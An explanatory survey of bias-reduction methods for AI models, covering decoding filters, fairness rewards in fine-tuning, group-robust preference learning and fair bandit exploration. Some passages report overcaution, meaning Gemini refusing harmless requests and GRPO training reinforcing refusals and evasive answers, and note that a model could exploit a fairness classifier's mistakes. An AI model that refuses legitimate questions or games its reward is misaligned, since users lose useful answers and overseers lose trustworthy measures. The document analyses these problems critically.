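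One prompt described nurses looking to the new lead surgeon. Without intervention, GPT-4o-mini continued with "him", and the judge gave the text 0.30 for fairness. With critique and revision, it wrote "her" and got a perfect score. Either word is reasonable in a single story, but a system that always makes this change will make every such surgeon a woman. A judge that scores one story at a time can't detect this new skew, but Zhao and colleagues' ratio constraint would.

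### Comparing predictions with the group hidden

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) runs the same model twice for every token instead of using a judge. The model receives the original prompt in one run and, in the other, a copy in which neutral placeholders replace the words that reveal a person's group. The placeholders are neutral because swapping in another group would introduce that group's stereotypes. Both runs continue the same text, so any difference between their predictions comes from the replaced words.

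If $\pi_F(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ with the full prompt and $\pi_M(v)$ its probability with the group masked, COFT blends them into

$$\hat\pi(v)\ \propto\ \pi_F(v)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_M(v)^{\beta}.$$

The group has its full influence at $\beta=0$ and none at $\beta=1$. COFT then removes every token for which $\hat\pi$ or $\pi_M$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and picks from the rest. If no tokens remain, which happened in under 1% of steps, it takes the most likely token in the blend.

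In one of the paper's examples, police stop a Latino driver for a broken taillight, and the model has to identify who probably received a ticket. The example treats each phrase as one token and uses $\beta=0.6$ and $\tau=6\%$. The last column shows the surviving probabilities after rescaling.

| Answer | Full prompt | Group hidden | Blend | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Latino driver | 38% | 5% | 12% | removed |
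| the driver | 22% | 34% | 29% | 53% |
| no one | 10% | 15% | 13% | 24% |
| the officer | 7% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| the other car | 5% | 7% | 6% | 11% |
| the pedestrian | 4% | 5% | 4% | removed |

For "the Latino driver", the blend is $0.38^{0.4}\times 0.05^{0.6}\approx 0.11$, or 12% after rescaling. That 12% would pass the threshold, but the 5% in the masked run does not. The most likely answer changes to "the driver", which refers to the same person without the ethnic label. If the system samples at random, though, the chance of naming the right person falls from 60% to 53%, because the filter also makes the remaining wrong answers more likely.

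The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a model's predictions on held-out data. The developer collects texts in which the correct next token is known and computes $1-\min(\hat\pi,\pi_M)$ for each correct token. With 99 such tokens and an error rate of $\alpha=0.1$, the developer takes the 90th smallest value, $q$, and sets $\tau=1-q$. On new text, the filter keeps the correct token with a probability of at least 90%.

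This guarantee assumes that the calibration texts and the new texts are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same distribution. The calibration texts must therefore come from COFT running with the same settings. Coverage was 88% when Fayyazi and colleagues changed the style of the prompts and 87% when they changed the topic. The guarantee also holds only on average, so coverage could be much lower for prompts about one group.

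More importantly, the guarantee limits how often the filter removes the correct token, not how biased the output is, so a filter that removed nothing would satisfy it. If the calibration text contains a stereotype, the stereotyped word counts as correct. The guarantee also weakens quickly beyond a single token. The simplest bound for $T$ tokens is $1-T\alpha$, which reaches zero after ten tokens at $\alpha=0.1$, while the standard experiments allowed 256. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose and suggest calibrating on whole sequences instead.

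The measured results are better evidence for the method. On BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes, COFT reduced Llama-2-13B's biased answers from 27% to 14%, compared with 19% for the best competing decoding method in the main comparison. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 47.9% to 47.5%, and a standard measure of fluency hardly changed. Generation was about 10% slower, although the paper elsewhere gives a typical range of 10–25%. Averaged over six bias tests, the bias score was 0.171 with the filter alone, 0.149 with blending alone and 0.129 with both, so blending, which has no statistical guarantee, contributes more than the filter.

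COFT can hide only the words that a person or program has identified as sensitive, so a name or neighbourhood may still reveal the group. Hiding words can also remove information needed for the answer, as when "Jewish" is hidden in "the Jewish holiday begins at sundown". The method requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The models in these tests are several generations old.

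### A verifier that changes the context

*AMBEDKAR* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) addresses caste and religious bias in India. A small draft model proposes five tokens, and a larger verifier, fine-tuned on questions about the equality articles of India's constitution, evaluates them. The verifier compares its predictions for the prompt with its predictions for a version that replaces a context word with its opposite, such as "discriminated" with "privileged". Both versions hide the person's identity. The system then outputs the token with the smallest difference between the two, so fluency affects only which five tokens the draft model proposes. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$.

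The paper gives a formula for the quality this costs. Let $p_D$ be the draft model's distribution over texts and $p_F$ the distribution after the fairness step. Measured by the draft model's own log-probabilities, the average loss is

$$\text{KL}(p_F\,\|\,p_D)+H(p_F)-H(p_D),$$

where KL measures how far the distribution has moved and $H$ how spread out it is. If the spread stays the same and each token contributes 0.01 to the first term, a typical 100-token answer becomes about $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ times less likely under the draft model. The formula is an exact identity and sets no upper limit on the loss. It also counts any departure from the draft model as lost quality, whether the fairness step has removed a stereotype or broken the grammar.

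The paper's bound on fairness is that if the verifier's estimated distributions are off by at most $\eta$, the chosen token's divergence should exceed the lowest available by at most $4\log 2\cdot\eta$. This is uninformative once $\eta$ reaches 0.25, and it fails when some probabilities are close to zero. Suppose one token leads to predictions of 0.1% and 99.9% for two possible next words, another leads to exactly 0% and 100%, and both pairs are reversed in the altered context. Errors of 0.1 percentage points can make the two tokens indistinguishable to the verifier. The chosen token's divergence can then exceed the lowest by 0.0079, but the bound allows only 0.0055.

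The main test hides the names of religions and castes in news passages and counts how often a model restores them. With GPT-2 Large as the draft model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the verifier, the rate fell from 50% to 24% for Hindus and from 47% to 11% for Muslims. Generating each token took 6.3% longer than with ordinary decoding.

A low score on this test isn't necessarily a sign of fairness, because the test counts correct answers as bias and a model can get a low score by knowing less. For example, one passage mentions a plan for a separate state called Khalistan. The hidden word is "Sikh", which a reader who knows Indian politics will fill in without prejudice.

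Mukhopadhyay and colleagues find almost no change in how closely the texts match human-written references, but they also report some failures. In one, the prompt stated that some people wrongly claim a certain group can't succeed in professional fields. The system replaced this report of a prejudice with a false generalisation, writing "All Dalits are exceptionally successful in professional fields."

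### Diversity in historical scenes

A similar failure occurred on a much larger scale in February 2024, when users found that Google's Gemini generated images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and of popes and America's founders as women or people of colour. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

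The intended rule makes sense for a prompt such as "a surgeon", which leaves the person's group open. If $x$ is the prompt, $G$ the depicted person's group and $q_g$ the target share for group $g$, the rule is

$$P(G=g\mid x)=q_g\quad\text{for every } x \text{ that leaves the group open}.$$

Gemini applied the rule without this condition, so it made the kind of mistake that demographic parity forces on a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Every pope has been a man, so a target of 50% women makes half of the images of historical popes inaccurate.

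It is difficult to specify when a model should apply a diversity constraint. In 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would diversify the people it depicted when the prompt specified neither race nor gender. "A German soldier in 1943" specifies neither, but the historical setting largely determines both. The system therefore needs facts about the scene as well as the words in the prompt. Requests for fictional or deliberately altered history are a separate case, because the user has chosen to depart from the facts.

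### The dispute over the right target

The Trump administration's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, used the episode as its first example without naming Gemini. The White House attributed the false images to diversity requirements that the model put ahead of accuracy. It also objected to a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A developer can test for this kind of unequal treatment by changing only the group in the request.

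The order covers language models that federal agencies buy and expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market. These models must be ideologically neutral and truthful, including about history. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and obtain documentation from suppliers.

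Neither document settles what an image generator should do with an open prompt. Suppose 25% of a country's surgeons are women and 100 users each ask for a picture of a surgeon. A generator that always draws the most likely surgeon shows no women. One that matches the profession shows 25, and one that aims for parity shows 50.

Supporters of matching reality argue that people treat pictures as information, so a generator that shows equal numbers of male and female surgeons misleads them about the profession. They also argue that any other target lets a company impose its own social goals on users who may not know about them. Supporters of a more equal target reply that the current ratio partly reflects past exclusion, and that millions of images repeating it may discourage women from becoming surgeons. They can also point out that an unconstrained model isn't neutral, because its outputs depend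 on which photographs people put online. In Zhao and colleagues' activity data, men appeared more often than women in 65% of the activities.

People who want generated images to match reality still have to decide which country and year to match. But they and those who want parity both have reason to correct amplification, where a model exaggerates real imbalances, since a generator that shows no women surgeons falls short of both the real share and parity. They also have little reason to disagree about images of historical popes. The remaining dispute concerns open prompts, where no single picture is wrong and accuracy alone can't determine the target. A developer can at least publish the target and when it applies, and let users choose a different one.

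## Fairness rewards in the fine-tuning of language models

Constraints at inference add computation to every answer, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights once and doesn't slow the model down afterward. Developers already fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning to make them more helpful, and they can use the same process to reduce bias.

*RLHF* (Sharma, Mehta and Raina, 2025) describes the standard method, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rewards each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If it scores one answer 1 point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

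Chasing reward alone can ruin a model's writing, so training also penalises it for moving away from the original. With $\pi$ for the new model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL measures how far the two models' answers differ. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the original model gives a stereotyped answer 80% of the time and a neutral one 20%, with rewards of 0 and 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the neutral answer rises to 65%, and at $\beta=0.25$ to 93%. Some bias therefore survives even a perfect reward, because the penalty that preserves the model's other abilities also preserves its stereotypes.

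A developer can add fairness to fine-tuning as a term in the reward or as a constraint, with its own Lagrange multiplier, on the reward model. The developer can also give more weight to groups for which the model performs poorly.

### One group of four answers

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

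$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. The table gives a worked example with four invented answers to the question of why there are more male than female chess grandmasters. The bias reward runs from 0 (very biased) to 1 (unbiased).

| Answer | Bias reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
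|---|---|---|---|
| "Women are worse at strategy." | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 |
| "Women dislike competition." | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| "Far fewer girls take up chess." | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| "I can't comment on that." | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 |

Training moves the model away from the stereotypes, but it reinforces the refusal twice as strongly as the informative answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps when all four answers are bad. With rewards of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, the least biased answer still gets an advantage of +1.41, so the model has something to learn from. But rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 produce the same advantages. A difference of 0.02, which may be entirely due to error in the reward model, has more influence than the difference of 0.8 in the table.

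### Results on Phi-2

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compared this method with two alternatives. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also learns from the model's own answers, but it trains another network, the critic, to predict the reward that each answer should be measured against. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and needs no reward model.

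The study used Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters that had not previously been trained against bias, and 20,999 prompts, including questions about social groups and the openings of online comments. The reward model was a small network trained on 2,930 sentences. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet had picked the most and least biased sentence in sets of four, and a ranking algorithm turned those choices into scores.

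| Test | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD: toxicity (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| BBQ: correct answers | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA: correct answers | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO halved toxicity on BOLD, a benchmark that prompts models for open-ended text about different groups, with no loss of factual knowledge on TruthfulQA. The BBQ result is much weaker than it looks, because all four models scored below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among each question's three answers. The reward model's training sentences also came partly from BBQ, so the test was not fully independent.

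Larger groups of answers improved accuracy on BBQ. With two answers per prompt, the advantages are always +1 and −1 however far apart the rewards are, and accuracy barely changed (27.8%). With eight, it reached 37.8%, but this required generating twice as many answers as with four.

Reddy and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead to its more stable training signal, since PPO's critic hardly learned to predict the rewards. However, they used the same learning rate for all three methods, which may have suited one better than the others. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a larger experiment, which fine-tuned seven models on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. DPO outperformed GRPO about eightfold on toxicity and threefold on emotional awareness.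 The two studies differ in their data, rewards and goals, so the choice of algorithm probably matters less than either result suggests.

### When evasion counts as fairness

BBQ has two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is some form of "can't be determined". In the other, it does. Reddy and colleagues tested only ambiguous questions, and their training data included 999 ambiguous questions from a similar collection, all with "Can't be determined" as the preferred answer. A model that always gave this answer would score 100% on their test and fail every question in the other version.

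Some of Reddy and colleagues' sample outputs are evasive. Asked to fill a blank with "he/she" in a sentence about an activist, the GRPO model wrote "the activist". Given the opening "We have a jihadist in the WH", it continued with a remark about a friend who had served in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues regard both responses as desirable and argue that the stable TruthfulQA score rules out a general loss of comprehension. But they used TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test, so the score can't show whether the model still follows instructions when it writes freely.

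When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, GRPO again reduced toxicity, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. Accuracy also fell slightly with DPO and PPO. They suspect that the 999 ambiguous questions were too few for Llama to learn from. If so, an improvement on BBQ depends heavily on training on BBQ-like questions and is weak evidence about bias elsewhere.

The usual way to discourage evasive answers is to reward usefulness as well. Suppose the four chess answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1 for relevance, and the reward is the average of relevance and the bias reward. The informative answer's advantage then rises from +0.63 to +1.64, and the refusal's drops from +1.26 to −0.15.

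Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, built a reward of this kind to reduce regional, ethnic and occupational discrimination found in China. They had language models write 3,000 to 4,000 prompts and answers in English, labelled each answer as neutral or discriminatory, and trained a classifier on the labels. The fairness reward is the classifier's probability that an answer is neutral. The rest of the reward combines five measures of quality:

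$$\text{Form}=0.30\,R_{\text{relevance}}+0.25\,R_{\text{length}}+0.20\,R_{\text{no copying}}+0.15\,R_{\text{fluency}}+0.10\,R_{\text{no repetition}}.$$

Deng and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3.1 using groups of four answers. Fairness made up a third of the total reward early in training, half in the middle and 64% at the end, so the model learned to write acceptable answers before fairness carried the most weight. The model's fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and its relevance score from 0.81 to 0.84, while its fluency score fell from 0.88 to 0.87.

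The fairness score apparently comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward. A model that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would therefore show the same improvement as one that had become less discriminatory. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on held-out examples, but this is only weakly reassuring, because fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers the classifier scores highly, including answers unlike any it was trained or tested on. Deng and Ji used no outside benchmark and made no comparison with DPO or PPO.

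### A constraint on the reward model

Reward models learn from human raters, and raters can be prejudiced. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, therefore constrain the reward model before it trains anything else. For each group $g$, let $q_g$ be the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the human rater preferred. Their version of demographic parity requires

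$$|q_1-q_g|\le\gamma_g\quad\text{for every other group } g,$$

where group 1 serves as the reference and $\gamma_g$ is the slack. Lagrange multipliers enforce these limits, as they do for classifiers. Comparing every group with a single reference keeps the number of constraints small, but two groups that are each within 5 points of the reference can still be 10 points apart.

Despite its name, this constraint is closer to equal accuracy, because it requires the reward model to predict each group's choices equally well, whatever those choices are. If raters in every group prefer the stereotyped answer, a reward model can learn the stereotype and still satisfy the constraint perfectly, just as a lending model can satisfy equal opportunity on discriminatory records.

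Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records raters' demographic characteristics, and used them to choose the answers to BBQ questions. With the demographic parity constraint, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They tested both versions of BBQ, and Gemma's accuracy on each stayed within a point of the original, so evasion can't explain its improvement. But the comparison is with the original language models. Measuring how much of the improvement came from the constraint would require a comparison with a reward model trained on the same preferences without it.

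Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a fairer reward leads to a fairer language model, and a limit on how much fine-tuning can widen the original model's gap:

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The limit is useful only for tiny changes. A KL of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by 20 points, and a KL of 0.5 allows it to grow by 100 points, which is the largest gap possible. A 100-token answer reaches a KL of 0.5 if each token contributes 0.005.

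### Whose preferences the model learns

A single reward model also has to average the preferences of people who want different things. Suppose one group prefers the shorter of two answers 90% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. If the groups are the same size, shorter answers win 55% of comparisons. If the first group is a minority one-tenth the size of the second, shorter answers win only 26%, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

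*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by using GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
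| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2 to 1, the reward model is already no better than a coin flip for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The algorithm does not require data on which group each user belongs to. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then fine-tunes the language model in rounds, each time using the reward of whichever group is worst off.

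In one test on Tulu2-7B, the max-min model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A model trained with a single reward, on data with a 10-to-1 majority, won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on equal numbers, which won 56.0% and 52.0%. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the remaining difference could be chance.

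*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that the max-min method works poorly when the worst-off group is small. In its replication of an experiment on film reviews, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. A separate reward model for a small group has too little data to learn from. The paper's method therefore learns a set of common traits from everyone's choices, and uses each group's own data only to estimate how much weight that group gives to each trait. The paper reports win rates up to 20% higher than with the max-min method.

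One film-review group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a model can satisfy both with reviews that are positive and short. Groups whose preferences directly conflict are harder to satisfy. If ten-elevenths of users want long answers and the rest want short ones, always writing long answers satisfies 91% of users. The max-min solution is to write long answers half the time and short ones the other half, which satisfies everyone half the time and lowers average satisfaction to 50%.

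Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid part of this conflict by including the user's group in the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. (They also abbreviate their method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the group-relative kind.) They adapt DPO, whose loss on group $g$'s answer pairs is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$, to minimise the worst group's loss:

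$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,D_g).$$

The algorithm updates the group weights much as Sagawa and colleagues do for classifiers. It also corrects for group size, so sampling a small group less often doesn't reduce its influence.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO. Adding group weights to this variant reduced the worst country's loss and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries, though they report the size of these gaps only in graphs. In simulations where two groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, adaptive weights helped, while correcting for size alone did nothing. They acknowledge that their method offers little when groups are similar in both size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

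For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the right one. If 40% of Egyptians choose one option and 35% another, the model learns only the first, so training meant to protect a country can ignore minority opinions within it. Ali and colleagues' ratings suggest that disagreement within groups matters. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement within each sex was also low (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Training on all the individual ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. *TPO* (2026) adds that group-robust training assumes that each group's preferences stay fixed, so it offers no protection if opinion within a group shifts.

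### Weighting patients in medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis avoids the problem of defining an unbiased answer, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, a method earlier called FairGRPO, reward correct diagnoses and build fairness into the weights. After computing the usual advantages, they divide each one by

$$T_g=\sqrt{N_g}\,\bar r_g,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of samples from patient group $g$ and $\bar r_g$ the group's average reward, and by a similar factor for the data set. A group with 400 samples and 80% correct answers has $T=16$, while one with 25 samples and 50% correct has $T=2.5$, so each answer about the smaller group counts 6.4 times as much. If one group is 100 times larger than another and equally easy, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to 9%.

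The models were trained on seven collections of medical images, including X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, with groups defined by age and sex. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary GRPO first and the weighted version second. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Measure | QoQ-Med3-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity gap | 10.4 → 5.5 | 6.5 → 6.7 |
| False positive gap | 8.5 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 5.3 |
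| Predictive parity gap | 16.6 → 22.7 | 22.4 → 11.7 |
| Accuracy | 76.6% → 78.7% | 80.0% → 81.8% |

With the weights, overall accuracy rose for both models. But QoQ-Med3's error rates became more equal and its precision less equal, while the reverse happened for MedGemma. Chouldechova's identity predicts this conflict when base rates differ. The paper's summary mentions predictive parity only for MedGemma, where it improved.

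When patients' age and sex are missing, the method groups cases by how well the model performs on them. These clusters matched the real groups only weakly (0.11 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). On MedGemma, this version raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, but widened the largest gap in F1 between groups from 0.080 to 0.107.

Reweighting also can't help with the hardest cases, where every sampled diagnosis for a patient is wrong. The rewards are then equal, so the advantages are all zero, and dividing zero by a small number still gives zero. The model needs at least one correct attempt before it can learn from that patient.

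### From answers to decisions

Reddy and colleagues mention résumé screening as a reason to reduce bias in language models, but their tests cover only toxicity, ambiguous questions and factual knowledge. A model that has to rank 100 CVs for a recruiter can't answer "can't be determined". The task also isn't ambiguous in BBQ's sense, because each CV contains plenty of relevant information.

A reward that scores one text at a time can miss discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Suppose a model compares an equally qualified man and woman for each of 100 jobs, picks the man every time, and politely cites his experience. Each explanation could still get a perfect score for avoiding bias.

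A developer could detect this by submitting the same CV under different names, as the mortgage audit in the first section did with neighbourhoods. The difference in selection rates could also serve as a penalty during fine-tuning. This penalty would depend on the model's decisions, so polite wording wouldn't reduce it. However, it would cover only the tasks and groups included in training, so a model that learned to treat matched CVs equally might still treat matched loan applications differently.

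## Exploration that may never favour a worse candidate

A lender that explores may choose a worse applicant over a better one because it knows less about the worse one. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed a rule against this, known as meritocratic fairness, in *Fairness in Learning*.

Suppose the lender can fund one loan per round, and each round brings one applicant from each of $k$ categories. Let $\mu_j$ be the unknown repayment rate in category $j$, and $p_{j,t}$ the probability that the lender chooses category $j$ in round $t$, given everything it has seen so far. The rule is

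$$p_{i,t}>p_{j,t}\quad\text{only if}\quad \mu_i>\mu_j .$$

The probability that this holds for every pair of categories in every round must be at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, the lender has at most a 5% chance of ever breaking the rule, which is much stricter than allowing violations in 5% of rounds. Joseph and colleagues considered a looser version in a follow-up paper, but saw no way to permit a small share of unfair rounds without permitting discrimination against an equally small group of people.

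The rule forbids favouring a worse applicant but doesn't require favouring a better one, so a lender that always chooses by lottery satisfies it. It also doesn't constrain group acceptance rates or limit the harm to the people the lender experiments on.

### Fair to apply but unfair to learn

The most profitable policy always chooses the category with the highest repayment rate, or chooses at random among any that are tied for highest, and this policy obeys the rule. Unlike demographic parity, meritocratic fairness requires nothing that a lender who knows the repayment rates wouldn't do anyway, so it doesn't reduce that lender's profit.

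The problem arises during learning. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm, keeps an interval for each option that very probably contains its true value, and chooses the option whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose the lender has made many loans in one category and estimates its repayment rate at between 0.58 and 0.62. It has made only a few loans in another category, so that interval is wider, from 0.30 to 0.75. UCB chooses the second category with certainty, because it might be the better one. If the second category's true rate is 0.45, applicants from the first lose loans to worse applicants until the upper end of the second interval drops below that of the first.

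Such mistakes become rarer as the algorithm learns, but they add up. If the chance of an unfair choice in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, the first million rounds still contain about 2,000 of them.

### Chained intervals

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm uses the same kind of intervals but refuses to act on a difference until it is nearly certain:

1. Start with every option active and give each an interval from 0 to 1.
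2. Find the active option whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Keep every active option that overlapping intervals connect to that one, directly or through other options, and drop the rest for good.
4. Choose one of the remaining options at random, with equal chances.
5. Update the chosen option's average and interval, and return to step 2.

Two options are "linked" if their intervals overlap, and "chained" if a series of links connects them. Consider a round with four applicants:

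| Applicant | Interval for repayment rate | Overlaps with | Chance under chaining | Chance under UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65–0.80 | Second | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second | 0.50–0.70 | First, third | 1/3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.45–0.55 | Second | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.20–0.40 | None | 0 | 0 |

The first interval has the highest upper end. It overlaps the second between 0.65 and 0.70, and the second overlaps the third between 0.50 and 0.55. The fourth ends at 0.40, below the start of every other interval, so the algorithm can safely drop it.

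The lender must give the first and third applicants the same chance, even though the first interval lies entirely above the third and the lender can be confident that the first applicant is better. The second applicant might be as good as the first, so the first may not get a higher chance than the second. The third might be as good as the second, so the second may not get a higher chance than the third. The third is worse than the first, so the third may not get a higher chance than the first. Only equal chances meet all three conditions.

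Suppose the true repayment rates are 0.72, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. Drawing lots among the first three applicants then gives an average repayment rate of 0.607, or about 11 fewer repaid loans per 100 than always choosing the first. UCB chooses the first, which is the best choice in this round. But the same intervals are compatible with true rates of 0.66 for the first and 0.69 for the second, in which case UCB would be favouring the worse applicant.

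The chain breaks as the intervals shrink. If further loans narrow the second interval to 0.56–0.67 and the third to 0.46–0.54, those two no longer overlap, so the third leaves the chain and the first two get equal chances. Once the first and second intervals stop overlapping too, the lender always chooses the first.

This can take a long time. After $n$ trials of an option, its interval in round $t$ extends in each direction from the observed average by

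$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((\pi t)^2/3\delta\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\pi$ is the circle constant. With four options tried equally often and $\delta=0.05$, the intervals are 38 points wide after 250 trials of each, and 10 points wide only after about 4,800.

### Why fair learning takes k³ rounds

Joseph and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{k^3\,T\ln(Tk/\delta)}.$$

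Average regret per round therefore becomes small only after about $k^3$ rounds, compared with about $k$ for UCB. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 1,000 rounds instead of 10 for 10 options, and 1,000,000 instead of 100 for 100 options.

The exponent in $k^3$ comes from the chain. After $t$ rounds, each active option has had about $t/k$ trials, so its interval is about $\sqrt{k/t}$ wide. A chain can contain $k$ such intervals end to end, so the worst active option can be up to $k\sqrt{k/t}=\sqrt{k^3/t}$ below the best. This gap falls below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $k^3$.

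A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this loss. Joseph and colleagues prove this with a set of options in which each shares a possible repayment rate with the next. With ten options, the fifth has a rate of either 50.0% or 53.3%, the sixth has 53.3% or 56.7%, and so on, each with even odds. Any two neighbours therefore have a one-in-four chance of being equal. A fair algorithm may not treat neighbours differently until it has nearly ruled this out, so until then it has to choose among all ten with equal probability.

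Telling apart two rates that differ by $1/(3k)$ takes on the order of $k^2$ trials. Each option is chosen in only one round in $k$, so the lottery lasts on the order of $k^3$ rounds. Meanwhile, the lender's average repayment rate is about 53%, although the best option repays at 67% or 70%. The proof also covers a weaker rule that only requires equal chances for equally good options.

The ladder is a worst case. If one option is far better than the rest, its interval separates early and the lottery is short. The loss is greatest when there are many options of gradually increasing quality, which arguably describes a pool of job applicants.

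### Learners that can output "I don't know"

In practice the lender knows more than an applicant's category. Each applicant from group $j$ has features $x$, and an unknown function $f_j(x)$ gives the expected reward. The rule now compares the expected rewards of the applicants who are present. How much reward the lender loses by following the rule depends on how hard the functions are to learn in a model called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner must either predict a value within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or output "I don't know", after which it sees a noisy sample of the true value. The learner is judged by the largest number of times it can be forced to output "I don't know".

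Joseph and colleagues turn KWIK learners into a fair algorithm by running one for each group. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender draws lots among all the applicants. Otherwise, the lender puts an interval of $\pm\varepsilon$ around each prediction and applies the chaining rule. Regret is low when the learners rarely output "I don't know", because the lender then holds few lotteries.

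The conversion also works in reverse. A learner can estimate an applicant's chance of repaying by pairing them with imaginary rivals of known value and seeing which a fair algorithm favours. If it favours the applicant over rivals with values up to 0.6, but favours rivals with values of 0.7 or more, the applicant's value must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. If it gives the applicant and several different rivals equal chances, the learner outputs "I don't know". Equal chances between unequal candidates cause regret, so an algorithm with low regret can't do this often. Fair learning with low regret therefore requires recognising which predictions are reliable.

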